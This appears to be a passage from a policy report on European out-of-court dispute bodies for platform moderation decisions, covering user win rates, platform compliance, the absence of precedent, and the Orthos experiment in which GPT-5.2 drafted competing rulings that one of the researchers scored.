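The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later cases about disabled accounts, and it has already chosen the next such case. On December 2, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a case about an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of Romania's fascist Iron Guard. Meta disabled the account in February, after a human reviewer judged that the picture broke its rules. The case may clarify how much context a reviewer should consider before banning an account, but it will not show the Board how Meta's language models make that decision.

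## Appealing outside the company: European dispute bodies and the Orthos experiment

Outside the European Union, a user who loses an appeal to Meta has few options besides a lawsuit and the small chance that the Oversight Board picks the case. In the EU, the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that must consider every eligible complaint. These bodies have made many times more decisions than the Board, but platforms do not have to carry out the decisions, and most of the bodies do not publish them.

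### One news post, three stages

Suppose a small Austrian news site posts the video of the politician's shooting on Facebook, with a description that reports the killing, and Meta removes it as graphic violence.

Article 17 of the Act requires Meta to send the site a statement of reasons that gives the facts behind the decision, names the rule, explains how the post broke it, discloses any use of automation and lists the ways to appeal. The site needs to know which rule it supposedly broke before it can argue that an exception covers its post. RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Austria's dispute body, describes complaints in which the statement was missing or only pointed to the platform's guidelines in general. Other statements gave the wrong reason, such as spam when the real ground was hate speech. RTR could not always tell whether the platform had failed to give reasons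 or the user had failed to pass them on. In Germany, the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most of them about inadequate reasons or hard-to-use reporting systems.

Article 20 lets the site complain to Meta free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and Meta may not make it by automated means alone. The Act does not specify how much attention a person must give each complaint, so a reviewer who quickly approves a language model's rejections might satisfy the wording. Still, according to the European Commission, platforms have reversed about 50 million (30 percent) of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. But HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found that some platforms had no internal complaint procedure at all, and that users often got incomplete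 feedback and no reference number.

If Meta rejects the complaint, Article 21 lets the site choose any certified dispute body that covers Facebook and the type of content. National regulators certify the bodies, the platform pays for the procedure, and the user pays little or nothing. RTR would check the application, ask Meta for a response and let the site reply. If the two sides still disagreed, RTR would write a non-binding decision. The Act allows 90 days for this, or 180 in very complex cases, and RTR averaged 43 days when it could reach the platform. The complaints RTR selected for its report include war reporting that a platform had removed as violence, so posts like this one do reach the dispute bodies.

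The result may depend on whether the body sees the site's description of the video. *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the bodies' joint position paper from the ODS Network, says a video might qualify for an educational exception for reasons that only its description explains. The paper objects that platforms tend to share only the disputed item and cite data protection law as a reason to withhold the rest.

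A newsworthiness allowance is harder to get on appeal than a written exception. The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe checks whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including exceptions that the platform applies with reference to human rights. The Centre could easily find that Meta had overlooked a written exception. But newsworthiness allowances are at Meta's discretion, so the Centre would have to decide whether refusing one, or never considering one, was inconsistent with Meta's policy.

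### How often users win

Among the dispute bodies, Appeals Centre Europe and Berlin-based User Rights have the most detailed figures. The table draws on the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) and on *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights. The 88 percent figure is calculated from the Centre's counts.

| | Appeals Centre, April 2025 to March 2026 | User Rights, 2025 |
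|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | More than 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Ineligible | Nearly half | 49% |
| Decided against the platform, all concluded cases | 88% | 84% |
| Decided against the platform, after a substantive review | 59% | 72% |

The first pair of success rates is so high because of default decisions. If a platform does not send the disputed post within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may decide for the user without reviewing it. It made 7,378 such decisions, 72 percent of its total, mostly about suspended accounts.

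Even the second pair of rates is weak evidence of how accurate platforms are in general, since people mostly bring disputes they expect to win. The rates also vary with the type of dispute. Among the decisions it reviewed, the Centre overturned 63 percent of those that left a post up and 52 percent of those that removed one. It reviewed only 14 removals of violent and graphic content and overturned six. The Austrian site would therefore find very few precedents for its video, even if the Centre published everything.

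Even when a user wins a dispute, the platform often changes nothing. User Rights found that TikTok handled nearly 90 percent of cases in line with its recommendations, while Meta did so in about 13 percent. Those figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so no change was needed. By a stricter measure, complainants got what they wanted in 69 percent of cases at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and less than 7 percent at Meta.

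RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported a much better figure for Meta, which by August 2025 had carried out about half of the Appeals Centre's decisions against it. But that figure covers only the cases in which Meta replied, and amounts to about 100 decisions. The Centre still receives no consistent data on compliance. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that they implemented.

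The news site could still go to court. Eder and colleagues suggest that a well-reasoned decision, unlike a default decision, helps users judge whether a lawsuit is worth the expense.

### Ten bodies without a rule of precedent

By May 2026 the ODS Network had ten members, each with its own rules of procedure. The Act does not require them to follow or even consider one another's decisions, and it has no counterpart to the precedent clause in the Oversight Board's charter. The closest provision lets a platform refuse to engage if a dispute about the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. This discourages a user who lost before a body in Berlin from trying another in Dublin, but it does not help a different user with a similar post.

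The technology industry wanted more consistency from the start. CCIA's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) asked for a framework that would keep users from shopping for a favourable body. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), User Rights set up an academic advisory board to develop standards that others could follow. RTR hopes that cooperation in the network will lead to a uniform approach across Europe. None of this requires a body to explain why it decided differently from another.

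Outsiders can hardly check whether the bodies decide similar cases alike. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions. Gradoni and Magnini's *You Are Orthos* described these in March 2026 as the only accessible collection of its kind. The Appeals Centre's report contains a few short case studies. There is little public evidence on whether the bodies cite one another.

### A few long rulings or many short ones

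Chu, in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, considers the dispute bodies a more legitimate model than the Oversight Board. Unlike the Board, they must accept every eligible complaint, most are not tied to one company, and a regulator can withdraw their certification. But Chu prefers the Board's openness, and wants the dispute bodies to publish their decisions, hear from civil society and recommend policy changes. She writes that they do not publish decisions. User Rights does, though she is right that the Act does not require it.

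Chu also criticises the Board for citing its Sudan ruling in the Bucha case without explaining why the Sudan video needed a warning screen and the Bucha photograph did not. The criticism is fair to the Bucha ruling on its own, but the Board explained the difference a month later in the Nigerian church case. It could do so because its rulings contain so much detail.

A short decision can be a useful precedent too. In one of the Appeals Centre's case studies, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude. The Centre found that the photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules require, and recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026. The Centre recorded the rule, the decisive fact and the remedy in a few sentences that another photographer could rely on. Nearly 3,000 decisions of this quality would answer many more everyday questions than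 the Board's rulings do. They would be less help with the shooting video, where a body has to explain how it weighed the public interest against the family's privacy.

### Two rulings for every dispute

Reasoned decisions take time to write, so Lorenzo Gradoni and Matteo Magnini of the University of Luxembourg tested whether a language model could draft them. Their system, Orthos, named after a two-headed dog in Greek mythology, writes one ruling in favor of the user and one in favor of the platform, and a person decides which is more convincing.

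Both drafts apply the proportionality test from human rights law. A restriction on speech must have a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary, and strike a fair balance between the interests at stake. The draft for removal has to show that removing the post meets all four requirements, while the opposing draft only has to show that it fails one. The draft for removal is the platform's if the platform took the post down, and the user's if the user complains that the post was left up.

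For the shooting video, the user's side could accept in its draft that sparing viewers distress is a legitimate aim and that removal achieves it, but argue that removal was unnecessary because a warning screen would have been enough. The platform's side would have to explain why a screen was inadequate and also show that the benefit of removal outweighed the harm to free expression.

In a first trial, ChatGPT-5 used the right vocabulary but got this logic wrong. The user's draft found that a removal failed the suitability step, then considered the later steps in case that finding was mistaken. The platform's draft used the same conditional reasoning, although the platform could win only by satisfying every step.

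The main experiment tested GPT-5.2 on 45 disputes from User Rights' published decisions, including disputes about alleged hate speech, misinformation, artistic expression and account suspensions. Google's NotebookLM condensed each dispute into a short statement of facts. GPT-5.2 received these statements along with instructions, a description of the setting, a summary of free speech principles and a sample ruling on an invented case. It received no real past decisions, so the experiment can't show whether precedents would have improved its drafts.

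One of the two researchers scored the drafts from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Quality | Draft for the user | Draft for the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about the facts | 4.96 | 4.58 |
| Understanding of context | 4.62 | 4.44 |
| Proportionality reasoning | 3.84 | 3.76 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.91 | 3.51 |
| Appropriate tone | 3.82 | 3.69 |

The pairs averaged 4.22 for plausibility and 4.07 overall. GPT-5.2 no longer made the logical error from the first trial. But the scores are weak evidence of quality, because they come from one person who helped design the system, and there were no human-written drafts for comparison.

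Only the difference in persuasiveness was statistically significant. Gradoni and Magnini think users usually had the better case, which fits User Rights' high overturn rate. The summaries may also have contributed to the difference, because they came from decisions that User Rights had already written, and someone who knows the outcome can easily describe the facts in the winner's favour.

Some of the arguments were good. In one dispute, a user had repeated extremist statements to criticise them, much as a news site might show violence to report it. The argument in the platform's draft was that people who watch short videos may take in the statements without the criticism, and that others can cut the criticism out. A body considering an exception for condemnation should be able to answer this argument.

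### What Orthos got wrong

Gradoni and Magnini did not compare the drafts with User Rights' actual decisions. Comparing outcomes would have shown little, since Orthos argues for both sides and one of its drafts will usually match. Researchers would learn more by checking whether the matching draft gave the same reasons as the real decision. They could also show people both drafts and measure how often those people choose the same side as User Rights.

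One actual decision is available from the news site Gript, and its case number matches a dispute in the experiment. In a TikTok video, a man told Syrians in Germany that it was "time to say goodbye". User Rights overturned TikTok's decision to leave the video up, because the video portrayed Syrian immigrants as collectively criminal and economically dependent and made no factual argument about migration. Orthos's draft for the complainant called for removal too, but it also invited TikTok to consider action against the man's account, which the complainant had not requested.

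In another case, Orthos invented an argument, writing that a user had said paracetamol was commonly available without a prescription. This is true of the drug, but the argument appears nowhere in the facts of the case. Gradoni and Magnini call this the only clear hallucination and consider it harmless, though a user who read the decision might object to being misquoted.

Orthos made a mistake that is more serious for news when it judged a satirical post showing the American activist Charlie Kirk starting a live video from hell. It treated the post as an insult to a living person because the facts it was given did not mention that Kirk had been shot dead in September 2025. The value of a news post often depends on something that happened that week. Gradoni and Magnini suggest having the system look up the people named in a post and add a short factual note before it drafts a decision.

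Orthos also performed poorly when one side had no case. In one dispute, a platform had removed a transgender user's ordinary photograph of themselves under its policy on violence and dangerous organisations. The platform's draft defended the removal with strained arguments, and the user's draft suggested a warning as a milder measure, though there was nothing to warn about. Gradoni and Magnini would let the system report that a position is indefensible. They would also add a third possible ruling in suspension cases, since a post may deserve removal even if its author does not deserve to lose the account.

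None of these changes would ensure that similar disputes end the same way. Two employees of the same body could receive nearly identical posts and sign opposite drafts, both well argued. Orthos would be safer if it also searched past decisions and required each draft to cite those that support it and distinguish those that do not. Under the reason model of precedent, an earlier decision would sometimes rule out one of the drafts.

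### The argument over a shared file

Such a search would require the bodies to publish their decisions. MLex's *EU online content dispute bodies should increase transparency, expert panel says* (2025) reports that User Rights' advisory board recommended in August 2025 that all the bodies publish anonymised decisions, but warned against rigid templates. If the bodies put their decisions in one public file, the Austrian site could cite a German decision about a similar video. The bodies could also see where they disagree, and platforms could find rules that their reviewers keep misapplying. Platforms must already report what share of the decisions they implement, and regulators could check those reports against the file.

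Privacy is the most serious objection. Removing names does not help much if a decision quotes a post that anyone can search for, and a decision about footage of a killing may lead readers to the victim's family. The bodies could describe the relevant features without quoting the post, and leave out cases about children or intimate images, although some decisions would then lack detail that a later user needs.

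The work of publishing decisions looks manageable at present. If preparing each decision took 20 minutes, the roughly 2,900 cases the Appeals Centre reviewed would take about 970 hours, a little over half a year's work for one person. But Gradoni and Magnini estimate, very roughly, that the bodies could eventually receive 1.6 million disputes a year. Publishing that many decisions would require about 300 full-time staff, so the bodies would have to automate most of the work or publish only decisions that settle something new.

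Differing national laws are a smaller obstacle than they seem. According to the European Commission, platforms based 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms and conditions rather than on illegality. Chu worries that 27 legal systems will produce conflicting decisions, and some speech is a crime in one member state and legal in another, but the file could label the few decisions about illegal content by country.

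Differences between platforms matter more. A decision about TikTok's hate speech policy is only a weak precedent for YouTube, whose policy has different wording. Chu reports a fear that dispute bodies with links to the Oversight Board will spread "Meta-trained" rules to every platform, and a shared file could speed up that spread. Each entry should therefore include the text of the rule at the time of the decision.

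The file could also entrench early mistakes, especially on subjects with as few decisions as graphic violence. The bodies could reduce this risk by treating the entries as persuasive rather than binding and marking those they no longer follow. They would also have to keep default decisions separate. Otherwise, a language model searching the Appeals Centre's records would find thousands of decisions in favour of users whose posts the Centre never saw.
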